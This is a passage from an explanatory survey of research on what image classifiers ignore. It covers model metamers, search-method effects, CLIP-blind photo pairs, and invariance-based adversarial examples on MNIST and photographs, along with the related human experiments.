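Their argument explains why a network may ignore useful cues, but not which ones. A network trained with cross-entropy can still use several cues, and with natural photographs, where no single cue is perfect, doing so often lowers the loss. The loss also can't be the only cause of shared responses. The regions that Li, Zhang and Malik describe result from ReLU whatever the training objective, and Sabour and colleagues could match activations even in untrained networks.

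The metamers also support the argument less clearly than shiftMNIST does. In shiftMNIST, the network had plainly failed to use the digit's shape. When a metamer has another picture's logits, the network may still respond to the visible change, but also to faint changes elsewhere that cancel its effect, as in the two-number classifier.

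## Do people recognise the images a network treats as equivalent?

Jacobsen and colleagues judged by their own inspection that a picture's meaning had changed while its logits had not, and Balasubramanian and colleagues did much the same. In *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*, Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019) built images that give a network nearly the same activations as a photograph, then tested whether human observers could still tell what the photograph had shown. People recognised images matched at a network's early layers, but not images matched at its deeper ones. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) extended the test to dozens of networks and several training methods in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*.

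The word "metamer" comes from research on colour vision. Two lights can contain different mixtures of wavelengths and still look identical, because they stimulate the eye's three types of colour sensor equally. Similarly, a model metamer is an image that differs from a photograph but produces nearly the same activations at a chosen stage of a network. If a network ignored only what people ignore when they recognise objects, every metamer of a dog photograph would still look like a dog to people.

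### How to make a metamer

Feather and colleagues used gradient descent on the pixels, as in feature matching, but they started from noise and set no limit on the size of the change:

1. Run a photograph through the network and record its activations, A, at one stage.
2. Make an image of random noise, with pixel values scattered closely around mid-grey.
3. Run this image through the network and record its activations, A′, at the same stage.
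4. Change the pixels slightly to reduce the relative difference, ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖, and keep the network's weights fixed.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for 24,000 rounds, halving the maximum step size every 3,000 rounds.

Noise leaves many ReLU units at zero, where the gradient is also zero and cannot guide the search. When the matched stage ended in a ReLU, the researchers therefore calculated the gradient as if negative values passed through it unchanged.

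The search never reaches an exact match, so Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if it passed two checks. First, its activations had to match the photograph's more closely than expected by chance, judging by a million random pairs of training images. This had to hold for two kinds of correlation and for a signal-to-noise ratio. Second, the network had to put the metamer and the photograph in the same class.

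If two images produce the same activations at one stage, they also do so at every later stage, but usually not at earlier ones. The researchers made separate metamers for each stage, so they could find the point in the network at which people stop recognising the metamers.

The two-number classifier from earlier shows why a metamer can be unrecognisable to people. Suppose the photograph is (1, 0), which has a score of 0.1, and the search starts from (0, 0), which stands in for noise. The gradient is (0.1, 5), so the search changes x₂ fifty times as much as x₁ and ends at about (0.0004, 0.02). The score now matches the photograph's, but x₁, the only number the person looks at, is still almost zero, so the image is neither clearly positive nor clearly negative.

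### What people saw

Feather and colleagues chose 400 ImageNet photographs, 25 from each of 16 familiar categories such as bear, bicycle, knife and truck. In each trial, online participants saw a photograph or a metamer for 300 milliseconds, then a patch of noise, and then 16 icons from which they had to pick one. Guessing would give 6.25% correct. In an earlier laboratory version of the task, people had scored 88.8% on ordinary photographs, and the online participants did at least as well. Each participant saw only one version of each picture, so nobody could recognise a metamer from having seen its original. The researchers analysed data from 270 people across 12 image experiments.

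Participants judged each image's category, not whether two images looked the same. Asking whether a metamer looks identical to its photograph would be too strict a test, because people can tell two dogs apart by details that a classifier can discard and still recognise both as dogs.

The table shows the results for metamers from the last stages of each network.

| Networks | Participants | Recognition of late-stage metamers |
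|---|---|---|
| Five standard networks | 22 | Near chance |
| Five networks trained on larger datasets | 21 | Near chance |
| Three self-supervised ResNet50s | 21 | Approaching chance |
| A self-supervised AlexNet | 23 | Approaching chance |
| ResNet50 and AlexNet trained on Stylized ImageNet | 21 | No better than with ordinary training |
| Adversarially trained ResNet50s | 20 | Better than with ordinary training, but below photographs |
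| Adversarially trained AlexNets | 20 | Better than with ordinary training, but below photographs |

For all ten networks in the first two rows, people recognised fewer metamers from later stages, while the networks classified them as accurately as the original photographs. Metamers from early stages were mostly close copies of the photographs, but many from late stages looked like noise. The metamers' activations generally correlated almost perfectly with those of the photographs, and the small differences in match quality didn't predict how well people recognised the metamers, so poor matching doesn't explain the failure.

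At the time, the first five networks ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th, 11th and 59th on a benchmark of how well a network's activations predict neural responses in the visual areas of monkeys. A network can evidently predict these responses to ordinary images well and still ignore differences that people notice immediately. The researchers then made metamers for two networks that recognise speech and asked 20 listeners to pick the right word from 793. The listeners' performance also fell sharply for metamers from late stages.

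A network that fails this test doesn't have the same invariances as people, but passing is only weak evidence that a network shares them. A network that just copied its input would pass perfectly, because each photograph's only metamer would be itself.

### Which kinds of training help?

People learn to see mostly without the labels used to train ordinary classifiers, so Feather and colleagues also tested self-supervised networks. Some had more recognisable metamers at intermediate stages, but at late stages the metamers looked hardly anything like the originals, which means labels are not the main reason people fail to recognise them.

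Another possible cause is that networks rely on texture more than people do. Stylized ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with altered textures, which make shape a more useful cue. Training on it is known to make a network's classifications depend more on shape, as people's do. But it had no detectable effect on how well people recognised the metamers of either ResNet50 or AlexNet.

People recognised more metamers from every adversarially trained network in the comparison than from its standard version. This was not guaranteed, because adversarial training teaches a network to ignore changes that people ignore, but does not directly teach it to notice changes that people notice. Control networks trained with random perturbations of the same size did not show the same benefit, so the perturbations have to be ones that fool the network.

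Even then, people recognised the late-stage metamers less often than the photographs. The scores also overstate how recognisable the metamers were, because someone choosing among 16 categories can do better than chance with a badly distorted picture. Among the adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not reliably produce more recognisable metamers.

A modified AlexNet that blurred its activations before shrinking them had much more recognisable metamers at intermediate stages, though its final stages improved little. Engineers normally blur a signal before shrinking it to prevent aliasing, but most classifiers skip this step. Aliasing can occur when a network shrinks its activations by keeping only some of the values, which turns fine patterns into false coarse ones.

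### Each network ignores different things

A metamer of a dog that looks like noise to people might still contain something that all networks use to identify dogs. To test this, Feather and colleagues showed each network's metamers to all the others. The other networks generally misclassified metamers from the late stages of a standard ResNet50, but did better with metamers from adversarially trained networks. Across 219 stages of many vision networks, the metamers that people recognised were generally the ones that other networks classified correctly. Feather and colleagues had also found in 2019 that recognition by other networks fell at roughly the same depth as recognition by people.

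So most of what makes these images unrecognisable is peculiar to the network that produced them. This counts against the idea that networks in general have learned a useful way of seeing that people lack. Adversarial training made a network's metamers easier for other networks to classify, which suggests that it helps by removing some of the network's peculiar invariances rather than adding new ones.

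Feather and colleagues discuss the possibility that each person may also have peculiar invariances, so that one person's metamers would look like noise to everyone else. Researchers can't check this by the same method, because it requires a complete record of the activations and a way to calculate gradients, and nobody has either for a brain. Feather and colleagues reply that several changes to networks greatly reduced the peculiar invariances, so a system doesn't need them to recognise objects. This shows that such invariances can be avoided to some degree, but it doesn't show that people lack them.

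In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) looked for human metamers more directly. They started from a photograph and changed it step by step along directions taken from an adversarially trained ResNet50. On each trial, a participant saw the original and the altered picture, then one of them again, and had to say which was repeated. The next change was smaller after a correct answer and larger after a mistake, so it settled at the size the participant could only just detect. The eight participants looked at a fixed point while the pictures appeared 4 to 12 degrees to one side.

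Participants needed larger changes to notice a difference when the direction of change came from the network's first layer than when it came from a later one. This held on several measures of how much the picture had changed. Kamao and colleagues conclude that the first layer matches human vision less well than the later layers do. Early-stage metamers were the easiest to recognise in the earlier results, but the two experiments measured different things. Feather and colleagues matched every activation at a stage, and an early stage keeps nearly all of the picture. Kamao and colleagues used summaries of each layer that discard the positions of features, and tested whether people could tell two pictures apart rather than recognise the object.

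The experiment doesn't show whether each person has invariances of their own. Thresholds varied between people, with a standard deviation of about 10% to 20% of the average in each condition, but this reflects differences in sensitivity along directions the researchers chose. A person's own invariances might lie in directions that the network doesn't reveal.

Feather and colleagues also suggest that the gap may exist because brains don't discard information the way these networks do. A brain could represent what an object is and which way it is facing as separate directions in the same neural activity. It could then recognise the object from any angle without losing information about the angle. Most of the networks in these experiments learned a single task, so little in their training favoured keeping information that the task didn't need.

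### Noise is not another class

A model metamer is not usually an invariance-based adversarial example. The goose that became a terrier clearly showed another animal, whereas a late-stage metamer of a goose mostly looks like static. Participants had to choose one of 16 categories, with no "none of these" option, but their wrong answers for late-stage metamers had no reliable pattern. This suggests they were guessing rather than seeing particular other objects.

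Under Tramèr and colleagues' 2020 definition, an unrecognisable metamer belongs to the garbage class, ⊥, so it isn't an invariance example. It is more like a fooling image, but the match is much closer because it reproduces a whole stage of activations as well as the final classification. Nothing in the search for a metamer pushes the image away from what people would recognise, so an unrecognisable result shows what the network leaves unconstrained even without an attacker.

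The two kinds of image can still come from the same set. In the two-number classifier, a search starting from (0, 0) gave a metamer at about (0.0004, 0.02). The same search starting from (−1, 0) ends at about (−1, 0.04), the invariance-based example from before. Both points have the same score as (1, 0). The matches that Jacobsen and colleagues found for a ResNet-152 also looked like the photographs they had started from. With an ordinary network, then, whether a match looks like noise or like another object can depend on the starting image.

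### Does the search method decide the result?

A photograph has a vast number of metamers, and each search finds only one. A different search might find recognisable metamers where Feather and colleagues found noise, or the reverse. Earlier studies had in fact reached conflicting conclusions about whether the late layers of standard networks match human perception. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, traced the conflict to the quantity that each search minimised. They wrote it in the general form

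‖g(x_t) − g(x)‖ / ‖g(x_t)‖ + λR(x)

Here g gives the activations, x_t is the original picture, x is the image under construction, and λ sets the strength of an extra term, R. They compared three choices of R:

- no extra term, as in the work of Feather and colleagues;
- a term that favours smooth, natural-looking images, as in many studies that try to visualise what a network has learned;
- an adversarial term that rewards the image for looking different from the original, as measured by LPIPS.

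A result counted as aligned with human perception if it looked more like the original than like the random image from which the search started. Similarity was measured with LPIPS as a substitute for human judgment. The table gives the percentage of results that met this criterion, using 100 pictures per network and the activations just before the logits. The ImageNet networks were adversarially trained with an l2 bound of 3, and the CIFAR-10 networks with a bound of 1.

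| Network | No extra term | Natural-looking term | Adversarial term |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet ResNet50, adversarially trained | 51.0% | 45.8% | 14.0% |
| ImageNet ResNet50, standard | 0.0% | 16.3% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet18, adversarially trained | 63.3% | 79.0% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet18, standard | 0.0% | 21.1% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10 VGG16, adversarially trained | 0.3% | 41.4% | 1.0% |

The extra term can therefore change whether a network appears to share people's invariances. Even standard networks share some of them when the natural-looking term is used, but hardly any network does with the adversarial term. The random starting image made little difference to the scores. Nanda and colleagues recommend using no extra term when comparing networks, because the adversarial term makes nearly all of them score equally badly and the natural-looking term itself produces some of the agreement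 with people.

The percentages depend heavily on LPIPS, which varied widely with the network used to calculate it. Nanda and colleagues also asked three online workers to judge each set of images made without an extra term. The workers judged that 99.5% of the results for the robust ImageNet ResNet50 looked more like the original, compared with about 51% by LPIPS. For the standard version, the workers' figure was 5.3%. LPIPS ranked the networks in roughly the same order as the workers did, but its percentages for the robust ones were much lower.

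Workers did not judge the images made with the adversarial term. LPIPS both guided that search and scored its results, so the near-zero figures may partly reflect weaknesses in LPIPS that the search exploited. But the examples that Nanda and colleagues print look nothing like the originals, which supports their conclusion that even robust networks have some invariances that people lack. The exact rates are much less certain.

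The workers scored 99.5% on an easier task than the one in which people recognised late-stage metamers of robust networks less well than photographs, so these two results need not conflict either. The workers saw the original photograph and only had to say whether the result looked more like it or like random noise, so a trace of the right colours or outlines was enough. In a second task, they matched results to one of three original pictures. They got 99.5% right for the robust ResNet50, 97.1% when the three pictures were similar to one another, and 38.4% for the standard ResNet50, where guessing would give 33%.

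Adversarial training doesn't always help much. The CIFAR-10 VGG16 was nearly as accurate and robust as the ResNet18, but the workers judged only 38.8% of its results to be closer to the original, compared with 96.0% for the ResNet18. The highest scores in the study came from networks with shortcut connections between layers, such as ResNets, and from networks trained by self-supervised learning with adversarial perturbations. Self-supervision alone had not been enough in Feather and colleagues' experiments.

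Feather and colleagues also tested a smoothness term, using a standard AlexNet and 20 participants. People recognised more of the metamers made with it, but fewer than with adversarial training and far fewer than ordinary photographs. The researchers object to smoothness terms because they can hide an invariance that the network has. They also acknowledge that their own search may not sample a network's metamers evenly. Uneven sampling can't explain the main finding, because even one unrecognisable metamer shows that a network ignores something people need. But it could distort a comparison between two networks if the search found one network's strange metamers more easily than the other's.

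### Looking for the most different image

Stretch-and-Squeeze, the gradient-free search introduced in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, starts with a reference image that strongly activates one output of the network, such as the logit for "cup". It then searches for images that are as far as possible from the reference at a chosen stage (the stretch) while bringing the difference in the target output towards zero (the squeeze). An evolutionary algorithm generates many candidate images, keeps the ones that do best on both aims and varies them again.

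With an adversarially trained ResNet50 and stretching in the raw pixels, the resulting images were an average l2 distance of 271 from their references, which is further apart than two ordinary ImageNet photographs usually are. The largest possible distance at this image size is 388, so the typical pixel value had changed by about 70% of the full range. The match was loose because the target output fell by 34% on average and the other 999 outputs could take any value, whereas a metamer has to match every activation at a stage.

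Stretching the pixels mainly altered brightness and contrast, stretching a middle layer altered texture and colour, and stretching a late layer altered the object's pose or the number of objects. A classifier should usually ignore changes of pose. To test separately whether people could still recognise the objects, the researchers asked 25 participants to classify the images into 12 categories.

At every depth, people recognised images from the network with l2 adversarial training more often than images from the standard one, which agrees with the metamer experiments. But depth had opposite effects on the two networks. The standard network's images were most recognisable when a late layer was stretched and least recognisable when the pixels were stretched, whereas stretching the pixels gave the most recognisable images for the adversarially trained network. Its advantage over the standard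 network shrank as the stretching moved to later layers. The paper concludes that this kind of training brings a network closer to people mainly in its response to low-level changes.

These trends don't contradict the metamer results, because "late" means something different in each method. A late-stage metamer matches the photograph at a late stage and may differ from it at any earlier stage. In Stretch-and-Squeeze, the two images always match at the target output and differ most at the late layer. The search also creates its images with a separate network trained on natural pictures, which keeps them from turning into static. This works like the term Nanda and colleagues used to favour natural-looking images, and it probably means the search misses many of the strangest images that the classifier would treat as equivalent.

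The decline with depth may not occur with every kind of adversarial training. With l∞ adversarial training, the images stayed as recognisable or became more so when the researchers stretched later layers. But other adversarially trained networks, not people, judged the images in that comparison.

### Photographs that CLIP can hardly tell apart

All these experiments use artificial images, which a classifier may never be given in practice. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) looked for a similar failure in ordinary photographs. The researchers ran pictures from ImageNet and a large web collection through CLIP's image encoder and through DINOv2, which was trained on images alone and tends to keep more visual detail. They selected pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2, and called them CLIP-blind pairs.

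The researchers then looked at the pairs, picked out details that CLIP seemed to have missed, and wrote simple questions about them, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. The test, MMVP, has 150 pairs and 300 questions. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both pictures, so guessing between two options would score 25%. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly, which would be about 92% of pairs if their mistakes were independent.

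The models tested were chatbots that accept pictures, many of which use CLIP to process them. In late 2023, only GPT-4V and Gemini scored above 25%, and GPT-4V was still more than 50 points behind people. LLaVA-1.5, an open model built on CLIP, scored 24.7%, and an earlier version of LLaVA scored about 6%. A model could score this far below chance if it tends to give the same answer for both pictures, because the correct answers differ and one wrong answer fails the pair.

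CLIP was probably only part of the problem. When the researchers replaced three-quarters of the CLIP activations in the earlier LLaVA with activations from DINOv2, its score rose from 5.5% to 18.7%, so DINOv2 supplied some of the missing detail, although the model became worse at following instructions. But LLaVA-1.5 scored four times as high as its predecessor while still using CLIP at the same image resolution, so CLIP's output must have contained more of the detail than the earlier model used. A similarity of 0.95 still leaves a small difference, which a language model with better training may be able to use.

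The differences within these pairs also count as semantic changes only in a broad sense. A dog facing left and a dog facing right have the same ImageNet label, so an ImageNet classifier can correctly ignore the difference. Ignoring it becomes a fault when someone asks which way the dog is facing. CLIP is used in systems that have to answer both kinds of question, and whether an ignored detail matters depends on the question. The researchers chose pairs on which CLIP was likely to fail, so the scores also don't measure how often such failures occur among photographs in general.

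A companion test, MMVP-VLM, measures CLIP-style models without a chatbot. Each model must match two pictures with two short descriptions. There are 135 pairs, 15 for each of nine kinds of detail, such as orientation, number and viewpoint. OpenAI's original CLIP matched 19.3% of the pairs at its usual image size, and the best of the ten models tested matched 39.3%. The largest model had about 5 billion parameters, nearly 12 times as many as the original, but matched only 33.3%. *Eyes Wide Shut?* concluded that larger models and more data had helped with only two of the nine kinds of detail. That finding is less secure than the overall scores. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) points out that a single pair moves a category's score by 6.67 points, so one run is weak evidence about any one category.

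*Guiding Diffusion-based Reconstruction with Contrastive Signals for Balanced Visual Representation* (2026) describes a way to improve these scores by retraining CLIP partly to reconstruct pictures, which should discourage it from discarding detail. The method raised the score of OpenAI's CLIP by 14.1 points and that of MetaCLIP, a version trained on different data, by 8.9 points. On a test of this size, those gains correspond to 19 and 12 more pairs. Even with the improvement, OpenAI's CLIP would match only about a third of the pairs.

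Current chatbots perceive far more than those of 2023, but they still make mistakes about visible details. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tests 21 perceptual abilities, including reading text, tracking objects and judging spatial relations, with 2,876 questions. All eight models tested before GPT-6-Astra failed the same 461 questions (16.0%) in all three runs, which suggests a common weakness in perception. GPT-6-Astra then ranked first outright in 11 of the 21 abilities but trailed Qwen-3.8-Max in colour perception. The benchmark scores only answers, so it can't show whether a model's image network gave two different pictures nearly the same activations or the model lost the detail later.

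## Does resisting small perturbations make a network ignore real changes?

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to keep its answer whenever an image changes by less than a chosen bound. This causes errors if a change within the bound alters what the image shows. Tramèr and colleagues argued that no single bound suits every image, and found that digit classifiers built to resist small perturbations often kept their answer when one digit had been changed into another. It is less clear how far this applies to photographs. Other experiments suggest that adversarial training makes a network's internal activations follow the content of an image more closely.

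### Why no single bound is right

For an image x with the label y, Tramèr and colleagues define ε*(x) as the size of the smallest change that gives it a different label:

ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) is neither y nor ⊥ }

Suppose a classifier gives the same label to every image within distance ε of an image x, and let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change to x that would make people label it differently. If ε is larger than ε*(x), the classifier must give its original label to at least one image that people would label differently, which is an invariance-based adversarial example. If ε is smaller, the guarantee covers only changes that don't affect how people label the image, but larger changes of that kind may still change the classifier's label.

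In the two-number case, ε* for (1, 0) is just over 1, so a classifier that is robust to perturbations of size up to 1.1 at that point must wrongly label (−0.1, 0) "positive".

A bound that is too small therefore makes errors possible but, unlike one that is too large, doesn't guarantee them. In practice, though, robustness tends to stop near the training bound. An MNIST network that Tramèr and colleagues trained with an l∞ bound of 0.3 scored 92% against perturbations of that size but only 7% against perturbations of 0.4.

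The right bound also differs between images. In their 2019 follow-up, Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others, so the same bound can be too large for one digit and needlessly small for another.

A better measure of distance might seem to solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance "aligned" with the oracle if, for any image, every image with the same label is closer to it than every image with a different label. Their Lemma 4 states that building an aligned distance is as hard as building a classifier that always agrees with the oracle. The proof works in both directions:

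- If we had an aligned distance, we could store one labelled example of each digit and give any new digit the label of the closest one. A new 7 would always be closest to the stored 7, so ten stored images would be enough for a perfect classifier.
- If we had a perfect classifier, we could define the distance between two images as 0 when it puts them in the same class and 1 when it doesn't. This distance is aligned.

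The lemma shows that finding a perfect distance is at least as hard as finding a perfect classifier. But a defence does not need a perfectly aligned distance to avoid harm, since its bound only has to stay below ε*(x) for every image x. Even a crude norm can meet this condition if the bound is small enough, though a smaller bound protects against fewer changes. Whether adversarial training does harm therefore depends partly on whether the bounds researchers use are too large.

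### Turning one digit into another

Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was then the only image collection on which researchers could train networks to resist large perturbations. Their attack doesn't use a classifier at all. It works as follows:

1. Take a test digit, such as an 8, and all the training digits with other labels.
2. Rotate each training digit by up to 20 degrees, shift it by up to 6 of the image's 28 pixels, slant it by up to 20% and resize it by up to 50%. None of this should change its label.
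3. Find the resulting digit that is closest to the original, such as a 3.
4. Change the original to look more like this neighbour.

For the l0 norm, which counts changed pixels, the attack lists the pixels that differ by more than half the range from black to white and groups them into clusters. It then tries every combination of clusters and uses a separate image-generating network to select the result that looks most like a real digit. For instance, changing only the cluster that opens up the left side of an 8 might turn it into a 3. This step halved the number of changed pixels on average, and the successful images differed from their originals by an average of 25.9 of 784 pixels.

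For the l∞ norm, the attack moves every pixel towards its value in the neighbour by up to the bound. The researchers used only pairs of digits that gave convincing results, such as a 1 with a 7 or a 4. One of them also altered 50 random test digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the bound.

Each of the 40 evaluators labelled 100 digits, half of them unmodified. The table shows how often people's label changed.

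| Type of alteration | Images with a new label |
|---|---|
| l0, automatic | 55% |
| l∞ 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| l∞ 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| l∞ 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| l∞ 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The l0 figures are inconsistent. Tramèr and colleagues report that at least 70% of evaluators agreed on a new label for 55 of the 100 images and on the old label for 34, with no consensus on 18, which adds up to 107. Jacobsen and colleagues describe what appears to be the same experiment and give 48, 34 and 18, but they also report a success rate of 55%. For the l∞ bound of 0.3, they give 14 images under the 70% rule and a success rate of 21%. The higher figures, 55 and 21, probably count every image whose most common label changed, whether or not 70% of evaluators agreed.

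The automatic attack is fairly weak, so its success rates understate how many digits can change label within each bound. The hand-made images are better evidence. With 50 images, a result of 88% means the true share is probably between 76% and 94%, so most MNIST digits have an image with a different label within 0.4. At 0.5, an attacker could turn any digit into a uniform grey square.

### How the classifiers responded

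Tramèr and colleagues then tested six classifiers on the images whose label had changed, counting an answer as correct only if it matched the new label. ABS ("analysis by synthesis") and its black-and-white version, Binary-ABS, are defences designed to resist several kinds of perturbation. The l0 Sparse classifier uses a mathematical transform to limit the effect of changing a few pixels. A dagger (†) marks results for images outside a defence's stated bound, so these images don't count as successful attacks on that defence.

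| Classifier | Robust accuracy, up to 25 pixels changed | Agreement with people, l0 images | Agreement, l∞ 0.3 | Agreement, l∞ 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 0% | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| ABS | 43% | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Adversarial training, l∞ 0.3 | 0% | 56%† | 0% | 16%† |
| Binary-ABS | 63% | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| l0 Sparse | 45% | 38% | 19%† | 27%† |
| Adversarial training, l2 2 | 40% | 27%† | 5%† | 19%† |

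Every defended classifier agreed with people less often than the undefended one. The 0% for l∞ adversarial training follows almost directly from the training goal, which is to keep the original label when an image changes slightly. That network gave the original label to 92% of test digits under attack at 0.3, but the original label is always wrong on the images in this comparison. All six classifiers agreed with people at least as often at 0.4 as at 0.3, because a larger change is more likely to alter a classifier's answer as well as a person's.

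The connection with robustness is weaker across different defences. ABS and the l2-trained network resisted changes to 25 pixels about equally well, but ABS agreed with people twice as often on the l0 images.

The samples are also small. Only 21 images changed label at the l∞ bound of 0.3, so 33% is seven images and 5% is one. For the 55 l0 images, the undefended network's true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 88%, and ABS's from 45% to 70%.

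The choice of undefended network matters too. The one Jacobsen and colleagues used in 2019 agreed with people on only 54% of the l0 images and none of the l∞ images. The defended classifiers' l0 scores were the same in both papers, so two of the five slightly outperformed this weaker baseline. The large gap in the table may partly reflect the strength of the ResNet-18, which has a different design from the defended networks.

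A second experiment avoids this problem by training one network design with different bounds. As the l∞ training bound rose from 0 to 0.4, the networks became more robust to perturbations but agreed with people less often on the l∞ images. Training with l1 bounds, which limit the sum of all the pixel changes, had the same effect on the l0 images. These results still depend on the same few dozen digits, but differences between designs are a much less likely explanation for them.

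The loss of sensitivity also extended to changes larger than the training bound. A network trained at 0.2 was only 6% accurate against perturbations of 0.3, yet it missed more changes of meaning at 0.3 and above than an undefended network did. Tramèr and colleagues report extra invariance even in networks trained to resist perturbations below 0.1. The argument about ε*(x) doesn't predict this, because it implies errors only within the bound. Adversarial training seems to have made these networks less responsive to image changes more generally.

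### A proof of the wrong thing

Certified defences come with a mathematical proof, so a stronger attack can't overturn their results. One such MNIST classifier is proven to output the original digit's correct label for at least 87% of test digits under any perturbation within an l∞ bound of 0.4.

Tramèr and colleagues ran the classifier on all 100 automatically generated images at 0.4, including those that people still gave the original label. The classifier gave 96% of them their original label but matched people's labels on only 63% (the paper's introduction says 60%). On the 50 hand-made images, it matched people's labels on 12%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits.

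People changed their label for 37% of the automatic images and 88% of the hand-made ones. A classifier that always kept its original answer would therefore agree with them on 63% and 12% of these images, respectively, exactly as this one did. The proof correctly shows that the classifier's answer stays the same. Treating it as proof of accuracy also requires assuming that people's labels stay the same, which is false for many digits at 0.4. The 12% comes from images designed to change people's minds, so it can't be used to estimate how often the classifier would be wrong in ordinary use.

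### Features that are too robust

These classifiers can miss real changes and still do well on ordinary test digits. Tramèr and colleagues give two reasons for this. First, MNIST digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, so the dataset doesn't contain images like the altered ones. Training can therefore make a classifier give the same answer throughout a large region around each digit without that region including a digit with another label.

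Second, the data must contain some pattern that predicts the label even after large perturbations, which the researchers call an overly robust feature. One example is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. This number should be little help in telling whether a handwritten digit is an 8 in general, but it predicts this fairly well in MNIST. It is also hard to change, because a perturbation of 0.4 raises a black pixel only to 0.4 and lowers a white one only to 0.6, so neither crosses the threshold.

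They make this precise with an artificial two-class task. Each input has d + 2 numbers, generated as follows:

- z is 1 or −1 with equal probability;
- x₁ = z/2;
- x₂ = z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2, and −z otherwise;
- each of x₃ to x_{d+2} follows a bell-shaped distribution with mean z/√d and variance k.

The oracle uses only the sign of x₁. The constant k sets how varied the inputs are. In the wider world k is large, and at k = 100, x₂ matches z only 50.5% of the time. But people who assemble datasets tend to remove unusual examples, so in the model the dataset has k = 1 + α, where α is small. With α = 0.02, x₂ matches z 99% of the time. A small share δ of the dataset's labels are also wrong.

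Tramèr and colleagues prove that the most accurate classifier for the tidied data agrees with the oracle at least 1 − δ of the time, but that an l∞ perturbation of a size proportional to 1/√d (0.01 when d is 10,000) can reduce the agreement to zero. This classifier gives some weight to each of the many weak features, and small changes to all of them add up.

The other result concerns a classifier that uses only the sign of x₂. Leaving aside the wrong labels, its robust accuracy is at least 1 − α/2, even for perturbations of 0.99, because x₂ is always 1 or −1. But the oracle's label can change after a perturbation of just over 0.5. For example, if x₁ is 0.5 and x₂ is 1, lowering x₁ by 0.9 to −0.4 flips the oracle's label but doesn't change the classifier's answer.

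Adversarial training with a bound of 0.99 would push a network towards this second classifier. The attack can reverse x₁ while the training label stays fixed, so the one feature that defines the class looks unreliable. The model's overly robust features are the opposite of the fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues described, which predict the label but reverse too easily. The model shows only that such features could explain the trade-off. The certified classifier is evidence that MNIST contains them, because without them it could not be both accurate on new digits and provably unresponsive to such large changes.

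### Do the same problems arise with photographs?

Removing a small object from a photograph can change the image only slightly in l2 distance. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet picture with a pineapple, at an l2 distance of 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry, at a distance of 22. Random noise of the same size was imperceptible. A classifier that gave the same label after every change of this size would ignore the noise, but it would also still label the first picture a goldfinch after the pineapple replaced the bird.

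These distances are much larger than the bounds in common use. The adversarially trained ImageNet networks in several of the metamer experiments were trained with an l2 bound of 3, less than a sixth of the distance to the pineapple. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off isn't yet apparent on ImageNet, because nobody could train networks to resist changes large enough to cause it.

Some perturbation bounds tested on CIFAR-10 are large enough to change the correct label of some images. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* gives the example of a frog that looks partly like a deer after a change of 16/255, though adversarial training still labels it "frog". Raising the bound from 8/255 to 16/255 in standard adversarial training reduced accuracy on unmodified images from 81.12% to 64.93%, and robust accuracy at 8/255 from 48.58% to 46.21%. The paper attributes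 the larger drop to conflicting labels, but larger perturbations also make the task harder, so the drop alone doesn't show that the networks ignored meaning.

Some labels change even at the usual bound of 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues attacked 10,000 test pictures, and 2,629 of them fooled their most robust network. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled each of the 2,629 and rated their confidence as high or low. A picture counted as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 were invalid.

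The network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer for 39% of the invalid pictures, or about 280. Bartoldson and colleagues call these pictures "deceptive". The rest were ambiguous. Removing all the invalid pictures raised the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated average for people from 90.46% to 96.46%.

The network's answer to the deceptive pictures changed along with people's, as it should have, so these pictures are not invariance-based examples. The benchmark counted the changed answers as errors, which means it rewards networks for ignoring some real changes. This pressure is still weak, because even the leading network in Bunzel's comparison scores only 75.28%.

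The exact numbers are uncertain. The three people knew the purpose of the study, and they mislabelled more than a tenth of the unaltered versions, since many CIFAR-10 pictures are hard to recognise. GPT-4's estimated score over the whole test set was 85.31%, about five points below the human score. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes similar cases on CIFAR-100, such as a house that both people and the classifier took for a road after a change of 8/255, but presents them as informal observations.

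*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) reports a larger experiment with higher-resolution pictures. Online participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine animal categories. Perturbations made with an ordinary ResNet50 hardly affected their answers, but perturbations of l2 size 30 made with an adversarially trained ResNet50 changed about 90% of them. When the attack targeted a particular category, participants chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing.

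Most of these pictures therefore have a differently labelled neighbour within an l2 distance of 30. The robust network, trained with a bound of 3, was still too sensitive to changes in these directions. People typically needed perturbations about twice as large before their answers changed as often as the network's.

But this method can't reveal excessive invariance, because the attack searches only for changes that alter the network's answer. The test by Bartoldson and colleagues has the same limitation. To repeat the MNIST study with photographs, researchers would have to follow the digit attack in altering each picture's content without reference to a network, and then check whether robust networks keep their answers more often than ordinary ones.

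### Why the internal evidence points the other way

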